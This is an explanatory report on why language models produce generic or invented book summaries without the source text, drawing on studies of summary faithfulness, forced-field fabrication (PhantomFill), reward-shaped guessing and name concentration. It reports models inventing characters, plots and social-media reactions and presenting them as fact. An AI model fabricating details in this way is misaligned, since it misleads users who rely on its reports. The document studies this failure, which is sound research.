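Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4's memory of a book helped it date the book's publication but did not clearly help it estimate how much time passes within a passage. When they gave it a 250-word passage and asked when the book first came out, its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the books it knew best and 14.5 years for those it knew least. It may have recognised a book such as *Pride and Prejudice* and then recalled the date from an encyclopedia. To estimate how much time passes, a model has to work from the events in the passage. GPT-4 seemed to do this better for the best-known tenth of the books than for the least-known tenth, but the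 difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues more directly separates memorising a text from drawing conclusions from it. They trained models on conversations in which people with invented usernames reveal things about themselves. The models memorised the conversations, but when given a username and ten descriptions, they did little better than chance at picking the one that fitted that person. A model that can recite a chapter may likewise be unable to say what it shows about a character.

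## Summaries written from the title alone, compared with summaries written from the text

Researchers can measure how much a missing text matters by asking a model to summarize a novel's plot twice, once with the novel in its context and once without. Hicke and colleagues did this with 150 novels and nine models, and compared the results with Wikipedia's plot summaries. On average, the models' summaries were much worse without the text, but most of the decline came from the smaller models.

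### Matching sentences to chapters

Two of the four prompts, one with the text and one without, also included Wikipedia's guidelines for writing plot summaries. According to the paper's appendix, the title-only prompts asked for the plot of a named book, not for a summary of "the above story", the wording given in the main text, so they didn't refer the models to a missing text.

The researchers split the summaries into sentences and had another model, GPT-OSS 120b, match each sentence to chapters of the novel. For each chapter, the model received the chapter and a whole summary, and marked the sentences that described something happening in that chapter. A sentence could match several chapters or none.

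| | Wikipedia | Models with the full text | Models with only title and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 990 | 763 | 477 |
| Names per 100 words | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Chapters that no sentence matched | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Sentences that matched no chapter | 9% | 5% | 23% |

The models' figures come from the prompts without Wikipedia's guidelines. Adding the guidelines changed the last row very little: the figures became 7 per cent with the text and 24 per cent without it.

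Length explains only part of the difference in missing chapters. Title-only summaries averaged about 17 sentences and full-text summaries about 30, while the average novel had 32 chapters. But across all four prompts, Llama 4 Scout wrote about 55 sentences per summary and missed 35 per cent of the chapters, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 26 and missed 24 per cent.

The share of unmatched sentences is stronger evidence, because a short summary has no particular reason to contain more of them. A typical title-only summary has roughly four unmatched sentences, compared with one or two in a longer summary written from the text.

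Title-only summaries also followed the order of the story less closely. On a scale where 1 means that the sentences follow the chapters exactly, Wikipedia's summaries scored 0.70, those written from the text 0.62 and those written from the title alone 0.50. Hicke and colleagues take this as a sign that models given the text were using it rather than just repeating what they remembered.

### Large and small models

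The paper's figures for each model average all four prompts, so they mix summaries written with and without the text.

| Models | Chapters missed | Sentences unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7b, Qwen 3.5 9b, GLM 4 9b | 43–45% | 19–27% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 3.5 27b, Qwen 3.5 35b | 35–38% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 | 17–29% | 4–6% |

The averages still limit how badly the commercial models in the last row can have done without the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 5 per cent of its sentences unmatched overall. Even if all of those came from the title-only prompts, its title-only rate would be only about 10 per cent. The same calculation gives at most about 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 12 per cent for GPT 5.4. For all nine models to average 23 or 24 per cent, the other six must have averaged at least about 30 per cent.

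The overall figure of 23 per cent is therefore a poor guide to any one model, because it is too high for a leading chatbot asked about a well-known old novel and too low for a small model run on a laptop.

### *Carmilla* from memory

The appendix contains all 36 of the models' summaries of *Carmilla*, Sheridan Le Fanu's 1872 vampire story. Laura lives with her father in a castle in Styria, Austria. They take in a girl called Carmilla after a carriage accident, and Laura falls ill. General Spielsdorf, whose niece Bertha has died of the same illness, recognises Carmilla as the vampire Mircalla, Countess Karnstein. The men find her tomb and destroy her.

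The smallest models had little of this to draw on when they got only the title. In one summary, Qwen 2.5 7b wrote about a Countess Dolmancé, who comes to nurse her niece Laura and may be a vampire. Carmilla doesn't appear. She does appear in the model's other title-only summary, but her victim is a Lucy Hiller in the Carpathian village of Törn, and Lucy's family drives the vampire off with garlic. That summary ends with a list of themes, including "the blurred lines between life and death", which would suit almost any vampire story.

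Several of the false names belong to better-known books. In GLM 4's first summary, a girl called Mary Russell goes to live with her aunt, Mrs Grose, and has a friend called Miles. Mrs Grose and Miles are the housekeeper and the boy in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*. GLM 4's second attempt included Laura Westenra, who shares her surname with Lucy in *Dracula*, and Walter Hartright, the hero of Wilkie Collins's *The Woman in White*. Qwen 3.5 27b, a larger model, moved the story to Blackwater Park, a house in the same Collins novel, and married Laura to a Mervyn Hesketh. Chang and colleagues had found that models also drift towards familiar books when they guess single names.

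Llama 4 Scout's summary included more from the book but mixed up some of the details. For example, it described Bertha as Laura's governess, who catches Carmilla drinking Laura's blood.

Without the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of the plot of Le Fanu's *Carmilla* right. Its summaries included the childhood vision, the carriage accident, the cat-like beast, the General's axe, the hidden tomb and the fact that Carmilla's names are anagrams. Its mistakes were small and easy to miss. For example, one summary has the body lying in "an inch of blood", but in the book it is seven inches.

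GPT 5.4's summary without the text also covered the main events, but it left out the travelling pedlar who notices Carmilla's sharp tooth, and it had the General recognise her portrait among old family paintings. In the story, that portrait is in Laura's house, and Laura notices the likeness.

### What an unmatched sentence means

A sentence can be true without matching any chapter, or match several and still be false, so the 23 per cent is not the share of sentences that were false. Hicke and colleagues say only that the smaller models tend to hallucinate more without the text, and the summaries of *Carmilla* support this.

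In Wikipedia's summaries, 9 per cent of sentences were unmatched, compared with 5 per cent in the models' full-text summaries. Many of Wikipedia's unmatched sentences gave background that the novel doesn't state, such as the year the story is set. Models without the text may also write more background. Five of the 18 title-only summaries of *Carmilla* open by classifying the work, usually as a Gothic novella, while none of the 18 full-text summaries does. Llama 4 Scout's title-only summary ends with the book's lasting influence on vampire fiction, which is true but isn't part of the story.

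A fuller check would need more than one category for sentences that the book doesn't support. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) proposes comparing each sentence of a summary with both the source and outside knowledge, and setting aside sentences that contain no fact worth checking. This would put the remark about influence and the marriage to Mervyn Hesketh in different categories.

Matched sentences can also contain errors. The matching model was instructed to accept a sentence if the chapter contained at least one of the events it described, so a sentence with one real event and one invented event would count as matched. The sentence about the inch of blood would very probably count too, since the men do open the tomb. For a strong model, whose errors are mostly details of this kind, the share of unmatched sentences could be well below the share of sentences that contain errors.

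Two expert readers matched the Wikipedia summaries of four novels by hand, and the researchers compared GPT-OSS 120b's matches with theirs. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its matches that were right with the share of the real matches that it found, was 80 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88, but the researchers chose GPT-OSS because it was much cheaper to run on thousands of summaries.

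An F1 of 80 leaves room for many mistakes, but random ones would affect both kinds of summary and are unlikely to explain the difference between 5 and 23 per cent. The test's reliance on summaries written by people is a bigger problem. These contain few invented events, so the score doesn't show how well GPT-OSS handles a sentence about Countess Dolmancé. If it tended to match such sentences to a chapter anyway, the real gap would be larger than reported.

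On balance, the comparison is good evidence that models given only the title write more sentences with no basis in the novel than models given the text. It does not reliably show how often the summaries are false.

The choice of novels also makes the title-only results look better than they would for most books. Every novel in the study has a free copy online and a plot summary on Wikipedia, which the researchers needed for comparison. The models' summaries shared little wording with Wikipedia's, but a model can use a plot summary without repeating its phrases.

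A model would have much less information about a novel with neither a free copy nor a Wikipedia summary. Hicke and colleagues didn't test such books. But because a model's memory of a text depends so strongly on the number of copies in its training data, a report on *The Holm Ferry* would probably resemble the tale of Countess Dolmancé more than Gemini's summary of *Carmilla*.

### When the remembered summary won

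With the most famous books, a summary from memory can even look better than one written from the text. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write five summaries of each of their 25 classics from memory and five from the full text. A model then judged every possible pair. The score for a book was

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*(*M*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ)

where *M*ᵢ is one of the five remembered summaries and *T*ⱼ one of the five written from the text. The value of *s* is 1 if the judge found the remembered summary more complete, −1 if it preferred the other, and 0 for a tie. With 25 pairs, the score runs from −25 to 25.

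Both models judged the summaries, including their own. The average score over the 25 works was negative for every combination of writer and judge, so the summaries written from the text usually won. For many books the score was below −20, which means the summaries written from the text won nearly every comparison.

Some books were exceptions. For *Ulysses*, the remembered summaries did better in most combinations of writer and judge. *The Count of Monte Cristo* scored above 20 in some combinations. *Hamlet* and the *Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini wrote the summaries, but between −25 and −3 when GPT-4.1 wrote them.

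The last result reflects how Gemini summarizes more than it reflects the poem. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries and found that Gemini's full-text summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were sometimes incomplete, even though the model hadn't reached its length limit. Gemini tended to go through a work chapter by chapter, and the poem has a hundred cantos. A summary that stops early can easily lose to one written from memory, even if everything in it is correct.

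For *The Count of Monte Cristo*, Fu and colleagues suggest that the models lost track of events in the middle of a very long text. For *Ulysses*, they suggest that the structure was hard to follow. Both explanations are plausible. A model trained on many guides to *Ulysses* has already processed the plot in a much plainer form than Joyce's. But the experiment didn't test either explanation, and length can't explain the result for *Hamlet*, which is short.

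The judges scored completeness, not accuracy. They were prompted to choose the summary that was more complete and contained events or characters missing from the other. They were given the two summaries but not the book, so if a remembered summary of *Hamlet* had added a second duel, a judge could have counted it as an extra event.

When the researchers read the four exceptions themselves, they generally agreed with the judges, so the remembered summaries probably did cover more of the story in many cases. But the paper doesn't count false statements in either kind of summary, so its conclusion that remembering is sometimes better than reading holds only for how much of the plot a summary seems to cover.

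The order of the summaries may also have affected the scores. In the prompt as printed, the remembered summary always comes first, so a judge that favoured one position would have shifted every score in the same direction.

### Errors that remain when the model has the text

Measuring faithfulness properly requires someone who knows the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) paid 14 people to check summaries of novels they had already read for pleasure. The 26 books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have memorized them. GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could.

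| Model | Tokens of text at a time | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 13% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 70% | 10% | 17% |

These models are now more than two years old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. Three of the five summarised the book a few pages at a time and then merged the results in pairs, so a mistake in an early summary could survive to the end. But a larger context didn't guarantee a more faithful summary, since GPT-4 did about as well with these short pieces as GPT-4 Turbo did with most of a novel at once.

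Kim and colleagues found that models made unfaithful claims even when they had the text. They didn't ask for summaries from the title alone, so their study can't show how much the text helped. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or a character's situation. For example, one summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* had a dead writer's mother confront the narrator about selling her daughter's manuscript. In the novel, the mother never discovers any such sale and never confronts the narrator, though many readers would expect that scene from such a plot.

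Some models also wrote generic statements even when they had the text. Readers complained of vague or generic writing in 38.5 per cent of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, but in none by Claude 3 Opus. Omissions were more common, affecting 52 to 85 per cent of summaries, depending on the model.

One cause of invention in this study was having almost no story to summarise. The researchers had left in the dedications and author biographies, and the last piece of some books contained little else. Some of the models made up parts of the story when they had to summarise these pieces.

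Later models still make mistakes when given the full text, as their summaries of *Carmilla* show. Qwen 2.5 7b wrote that the General had been hunting vampires for over a century. Qwen 3.5 9b called the General's dead niece Millarca, the alias of the vampire who killed her. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote that the General had left Carmilla in the narrator's care, but Carmilla's supposed mother did that. Unlike Countess Dolmancé, the people and most of the events in these errors come from the book, but the models connected them wrongly.

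Having the text also skewed summaries towards the ending. In the study of 150 novels, models with the full text gave more space to the end of the story than Wikipedia's editors did, while models without it were closer to Wikipedia in this respect. Kim and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in Claude 3 Opus, which overemphasised the ending in at least a fifth of its summaries.

To look for a possible reason, Hicke and colleagues measured the attention weights in Qwen 3.5 9b, which control how strongly each part of the context affects the next token. In 86 or 95 per cent of the model's sentences about *Carmilla*, depending on the prompt, the chapter with the most weight was one that the sentence described. *Carmilla* has 17 chapters in their edition. For *Rookwood*, which has 51, the figure was 25 or 33 per cent. The model seems to have had more trouble finding the right chapter in the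 longer book, although four novels and one small model are too few to establish a general rule.

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave eight models the full text of recent novels, most published after January 2025, and asked 814 questions about themes, supporting ideas and specific facts in particular parts. The models had the most difficulty with the specific facts, and their answers also depended on where in the book the information was. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced, but this weakness is relevant to book reports because specific facts distinguish a report on one novel from a report on its genre.

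Asking a second model to check the summary only partly solves the problem. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a whole novel and a single claim, it identified faithful claims well but had an F1 score of only about 48 on unfaithful ones. Deng and colleagues got better results by checking each answer against a 4,000-token passage instead of the whole book. Their automatic checks agreed with experts more than 90 per cent of the time, but the method works only if the relevant passage has already been identified.

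*LongNovel* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a similar task. The models receive between about 16,000 and 100,000 tokens of fiction with a summary, and decide whether the summary contains a hallucination. Half of the 600 test summaries contain one by design, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary summaries. The study describes the task as challenging for current models, even though the evidence they need is in the context.

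## Why the gaps are filled with stock phrases and invented details

Most of the models that summarised *Carmilla* from memory had learned something about it. The gap-filling is easier to follow with a book a model has learned nothing about, such as *The Holm Ferry*, the invented novel about Karin and her father's ferry, this time without the careless review. A user gives a chatbot only the title and an author's name, Birgit Lund (also invented), and asks for a report.

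### Averaging over the books it might be

The request still carries some information. Lund is a Scandinavian surname, a holm is a small island, and a ferry suggests a community that depends on it. Many novels would fit these clues, and each of them would make some words more likely than others. An ideal predictor would average over them:

*P*(next word | title, author) = Σ *P*(book | title, author) × *P*(next word | book)

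The sum runs over every novel that this one might be. A real model doesn't store a list of these novels and can only approximate the sum through its weights. But training pushes its predictions towards this average, because no other prediction is better when the model can't identify the novel.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a simple case of this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model from Meta, to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. In one version of the training set, the answers to questions already familiar to the model were spread evenly over the four letters, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards 50 per cent B and 50 per cent C, whatever the question. When the answers to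 the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly, its predictions on new unfamiliar questions also became even.

Kang and colleagues call this fallback an intelligent "blind guess". In their experiment, the average came from the post-training examples, not from the whole corpus, so post-training can change what a model falls back on.

### Five vague statements and five guesses

In the report on *The Holm Ferry*, the average varies widely from one sentence to the next. After "The novel explores themes of", words such as "family", "memory" and "loss" get high probabilities because they appear in reports on many kinds of novels, but the heroine's name has hundreds of candidates, none of them very likely.

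Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose a typical statement about themes fits 60 per cent of the novels that *The Holm Ferry* might be, while the most likely name for the heroine, Ingrid, is right for 4 per cent. Suppose also that the model makes five statements of either kind, each right or wrong independently of the others.

| | Five vague statements | Five specific guesses |
|---|---|---|
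| Chance that each is right | 60% | 4% |
| Chance that all five are right | 0.6⁵, about 8% | 0.04⁵, about 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that none is right | 0.4⁵, about 1% | 0.96⁵, about 82% |
| Average number right | 3 | 0.2 |

The 60 per cent is the chance that the statement fits the book. The chance that the model writes that exact sentence is far smaller, because it could word the same theme in many ways. The 8 per cent figure assumes that the five themes are independent, but novels about the weight of the past are often about families too, so the chance that all five fit is probably higher.

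Even the vague report is therefore likely to contain a mistake. But *The Holm Ferry* is about family and its heroine is not called Ingrid, so a reader who knows the novel would find the vague report mostly acceptable, while the specific report would be almost entirely wrong.

### When a vague answer won't fit

A model writing prose can often keep to safer statements, but it has much less choice if the user asks for the heroine's name or the year of publication. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested this difference by asking the same question and changing only the form of the answer.

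One set of inputs was 40 social media posts with their like and reply counts but without the text of any reply, so the inputs didn't show what people thought. Thirteen models had to describe the reaction, either in a few sentences or by filling in a form that software could read. One version of the form accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank in every field. The other required a mood from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. The table gives the share of answers that contained an invented reaction.

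| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 was almost perfectly honest in prose but invented something every time the form allowed no other answer. Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials. Opus refused in 39 of 53.

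Sonnet and most of the smaller models also invented reactions in prose. Evidently, models don't always give a vague or cautious answer even when they have room to.

Requests for detail don't always cause models to invent it. Usman's second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 but didn't invent any quotations. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write that no quotation was available, while the mood field accepted only words from a list. When the tickets included the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly.

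An ordinary sentence can push a model to invent a detail, much as a required field can. Once a model has written "The heroine, a young woman called", nearly every grammatical continuation is a name. A model that didn't know the name would have needed to begin the sentence differently to avoid inventing one. This is only an analogy, because Usman tested posts and tickets rather than reports on novels. The benchmark is also one researcher's work.

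The same model can also become vague or inventive depending on how it is trained. Kang and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to describe the plots of films and books. The first learned from example plots, and the second went through further training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet series, the first version described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The second called it a series of short films featuring puppets. "Short films" was also wrong, but the second description included fewer details that could be false.

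The labels behind that training gave 2 points for each true fact and took away 3 for each false one. For a statement with a probability *p* of being true, the expected score is

2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

which is positive only if *p* is above 60 per cent. Under this rule, the themes in the worked example would just break even, and "Ingrid" would lose 2.8 points. The share of true facts in the plots rose from 45 per cent in the first version to 80 per cent in the second. With a less careful reward, which tended to overrate unfamiliar claims, it reached only 54 per cent.

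Models that aren't trained to match their level of detail to their confidence often give more detail than they can support. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) proposes a less precise answer in such cases, such as the year of Einstein's birth when the model is unsure of the day. Ellinger and Groh asked four models when and where well-known people were born and died, 20 times for each fact. They then trained each model to give the most precise answer that at least 16 of its 20 attempts agreed on, or to say "I don't know" if there was none.

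This raised the models' accuracy on dates by between 9 and 42 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, because a correct year counted as correct even if the reference gave the exact day. But a second score, which gave less credit for coarser answers, also rose for all four models. It gives 1 point for the correct day, about 0.54 for a correct year and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a 20 per cent chance of getting the day right and a 90 per cent chance of getting the year right would average −0.6 points if it gave the day and about 0.39 if it gave only the year.

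*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) found a similar trade-off on two sets of factual questions, where rewriting claims to be less specific made them more often true. A generic book report is much too vague. It describes "a character facing change", which tells the reader almost nothing, when "a young woman on a Scandinavian island" would be coarse but still useful.

### How a 4 per cent favourite becomes the usual answer

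A name with a probability of 4 per cent should appear in only one report in 25. Whether it does depends partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures widen the gap between the most likely option and the rest. In the invented example, suppose Ingrid has a probability of 4 per cent, 20 other names have 2 per cent each and another 56 have 1 per cent each.

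| Temperature | How often the model picks Ingrid | How often Ingrid is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 4% |

At a temperature of 0, the software always chooses the most probable option. Someone who asks the same question five times at a low temperature will probably get the same name each time, and may take this as a sign that the model has learned about the novel. The last column doesn't change, because the setting affects only how the software chooses from the probabilities, not what the model has learned.

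### How one invention leads to the next

Once the name is in the report, it is part of the context and affects every later token. "Ingrid" may have started at 4 per cent, but in the next sentence about the heroine its probability is close to 100 per cent, because book reports usually call a character by the same name throughout. The same happens with the plot. If the model has Ingrid find a letter in the harbour office, a family secret becomes much more likely. If the letter names her real mother, a confrontation with the woman who raised her is a natural next scene. Each step is plausible given the last one, so the finished report is coherent even though nothing in it happens in the novel.

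Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that an early mistake can lead a model to make claims it would otherwise reject. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false explanation. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. These are old models, and the questions had answers that the models could partly check. With *The Holm Ferry*, asking separately about the letter would help less, because the weights contain nothing to contradict it.

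*Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a plot built around invented details. DeepSeek-R1 had to summarise Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle* from memory, and apparently wrote about an amateur scientist called Franklod Farnsworth who invents a time machine. The paper attributes the errors to the television adaptation. Its description of the summary comes from another model, Llama 3.1 8b, which was judging the summary and mistakenly called the antiques dealer Robert Childan "Frank Childan".

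### What post-training adds

Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, because assistants often repeat themselves even at a temperature of 1. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces some of this to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like familiar text that is easy to process. If raters do too, training on their ratings will make a model's answers more typical.

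To test this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. They picked out 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that raters had marked as equally correct, and measured how probable each answer was under a base model. They then fitted the equation

rating = true quality + *α* × log *P*₀(answer) + noise

where *P*₀ is the base model's probability. If raters didn't care how typical an answer was, *α* would be zero. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters gave better marks for helpfulness to the more typical of two equally correct answers.

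The next step is mathematical. Post-training usually raises the expected rating while penalising the model for moving too far from the base model. With *β* for the strength of that penalty, the best possible result is

*P*₁(answer) ∝ *P*₀(answer)^*γ* × exp(true quality / *β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power *γ* matters. This acts like a lower temperature, with *γ* in place of 1/*T*. If *α* and *β* were equal, *γ* would be 2, and Ingrid's probability would rise from 4 to 11 per cent, as it does at a temperature of 0.5.

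The argument seems to apply well to unread books. A rater who has never read *The Holm Ferry* can't tell the right heroine's name from a wrong one, so all plausible names score the same, and familiarity can decide between them. But the fitted values don't prove that raters like familiarity for its own sake, because a typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, and a mark for correctness doesn't capture those merits. The formula also describes an ideal end point that actual training may not reach.

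The models' own probabilities give more direct evidence of a narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that assistants' token probabilities concentrate on one answer and traces this to post-training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarises work which found that this concentration grew at every stage of post-training, although the same models could describe the correct spread of answers when asked.

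This is why the method in *Verbalized Sampling* works. A model prompted for one US state mostly produces California or Texas, but when prompted for several states with their probabilities, it produces a distribution close to how often each state's name appears in a large text collection. In creative writing, the technique made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. For a novel the model hasn't read, it might show that Ingrid was only one of many candidate names, but it couldn't supply the name Karin.

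### Elias, Mara and Elara

The names that models favour often aren't common in fiction, which suggests that post-training does more than strengthen the base model's preferences. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times, with no further instructions. Elias appeared in 26.5 per cent of the stories, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse.

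The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. It was also rare in the corpus of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public. It was more common in the stories used for OLMo's post-training, at about 53 occurrences per million words, but the generated stories had 2,428 per million. Fewer than 4 per cent of the post-training stories contained any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found most typical of the generated stories.

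A small part of the post-training data seems to have had a large effect. The share of stories with one of the 11 words rose from 3.0 per cent in the first stage of post-training to 10.9 per cent in the last, which suggests that the stages that use preferences and rewards caused the increase. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content and so towards these harmless stories, but they didn't test this.

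A model could therefore take an invented heroine's name from at least two sources. The wrong names in the *Carmilla* summaries came largely from famous Victorian novels. A title and author give a model strong hints about period and country, and a Danish island, for example, suits the name Ingrid better than Elara. A request with fewer hints may leave more room for the names that post-training favours.

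### Asking for a fixed length

Assistants also learn to follow instructions about length. The title and author of *The Holm Ferry* might support three reasonable sentences. If the user asks for 800 words, the model has to write about 40, and the other 37 can only be generic or invented. In the study of 150 novels, summaries written without the text were much shorter than those written from it. A model that must reach a set length can't limit filler and invention by writing less.

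More sentences also mean more chances to be wrong. With ten vague statements instead of five, the chance that all of them fit falls from 8 per cent to 0.6 per cent. A request for a set number of items has a similar effect. Someone who asks for 15 new summer novels will tend to get 15 titles, even if the model has reliable information about only five.

Training seldom discourages models from filling gaps with stock phrases and invented details. Raters comparing a complete answer with a shorter one may not know that the complete one is false. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and the usual tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models standing in for human raters rely too much on incidental features of the answers they learned from, and that the standard method of post-training can magnify this reliance.

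### Similar answers from different models

Asking a second chatbot may not be a good check, because it may well give similar answers to the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured how similar the answers were using a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Unrelated answers had a similarity score between 0.1 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82.

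Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on text from other models, but companies don't publish enough about their data to settle the question.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But nobody collected answers from people for comparison, and people may also give similar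 answers when asked for a metaphor about time.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated that request with 15 newer models and found that 80.5 per cent of 750 answers compared time to a river. The rest used many less common images. This is roughly what one would expect if one answer is much more likely than any of its many alternatives, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

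Names are easier to count than ideas. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random would share a name:

*S* = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *cᵢ* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the total number of named characters. In ordinary stories the average was 7.3 per cent, the same as if every character's name were picked at random from a list of only about 14.

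Forbidding the usual names led the models to overuse others, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. Asking for several sets of names with probabilities, and avoiding those already used, brought the figure down to 0.4 per cent. This helps with fiction, where any suitable name will do, but it wouldn't make a report on an existing novel more accurate.

Agreement between two chatbots can be weak evidence that a detail is right. If neither knew anything about the book and both had the invented probabilities for Karin's name at a temperature of 0.2, they would give the same name about 36 per cent of the time, and that name would nearly always be Ingrid.

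### Could it just be a house style?

A simpler explanation is that post-training has given assistants a generic style that they use for everything, from advertisements to reports on unread books. The lighthouse stories support this view, since a model asked to make up a story isn't missing any facts. So do the complaints that Kim and colleagues collected about vague summaries from models that had been given the novels.

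House style may explain why a report contains a letter and a family secret, but it can't explain the false names, because a model with the text of *The Holm Ferry* would call the heroine Karin. It also doesn't easily explain why Llama 2, in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, described unfamiliar works less informatively than familiar ones. Its training was the same for both, so a fixed style should have affected them equally. The Llama 2 evidence, however, consists of a few printed examples from one old model that had been trained specifically to avoid false facts.

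A better test would measure how generic each statement is, for instance by having readers check whether it also fits 20 other novels of the same kind. The two explanations predict different results on this test.

| Comparison | If the vagueness is only house style | If it also fills gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The same novel with and without the text | Equally generic | More generic without the text |
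| Famous and obscure novels, from the title alone | Equally generic | More generic for obscure novels |
| Short and long reports without the text | Equally generic | More generic as the length grows |
| An assistant and its base model, without the text | Much less generic in the base model | Generic in both |

The reports would have to be the same length in every comparison except the third. The researchers would also need to count invented details separately, because a model might fill the gap with an invented detail, such as a yellow dog, instead of a generic theme. A report full of false names would then look less generic than an honest one.

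Hicke and colleagues already have much of the material for the first comparison. Their title-only summaries contained fewer names per 100 words than those written from the text, which favours gap-filling. However, they scored each sentence by whether it matched a chapter and did not measure how many other novels it would fit. Both explanations could easily be partly right. In that case, the title-only summaries would be more generic than those written from the text, which would still contain more stock phrases than Wikipedia's.

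## Why the model does not say that it has not read the book

A model that lacks the text of a novel could avoid most of these inventions by writing that it has not seen the book, and assistants sometimes do this. ChatGPT told Fiona that it had no access to the full text of *The Savage Detectives*, but only after she asked, at the end of a very long conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in Usman's forms with required fields, but often invented a reaction in prose.

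Research on the internal workings of models suggests that they have a signal for unfamiliar names, which helps determine whether they decline to answer. The signal can fail when a model recognizes the name but lacks the facts. The way developers score answers probably matters too, because most tests give no credit for answering "I don't know".

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

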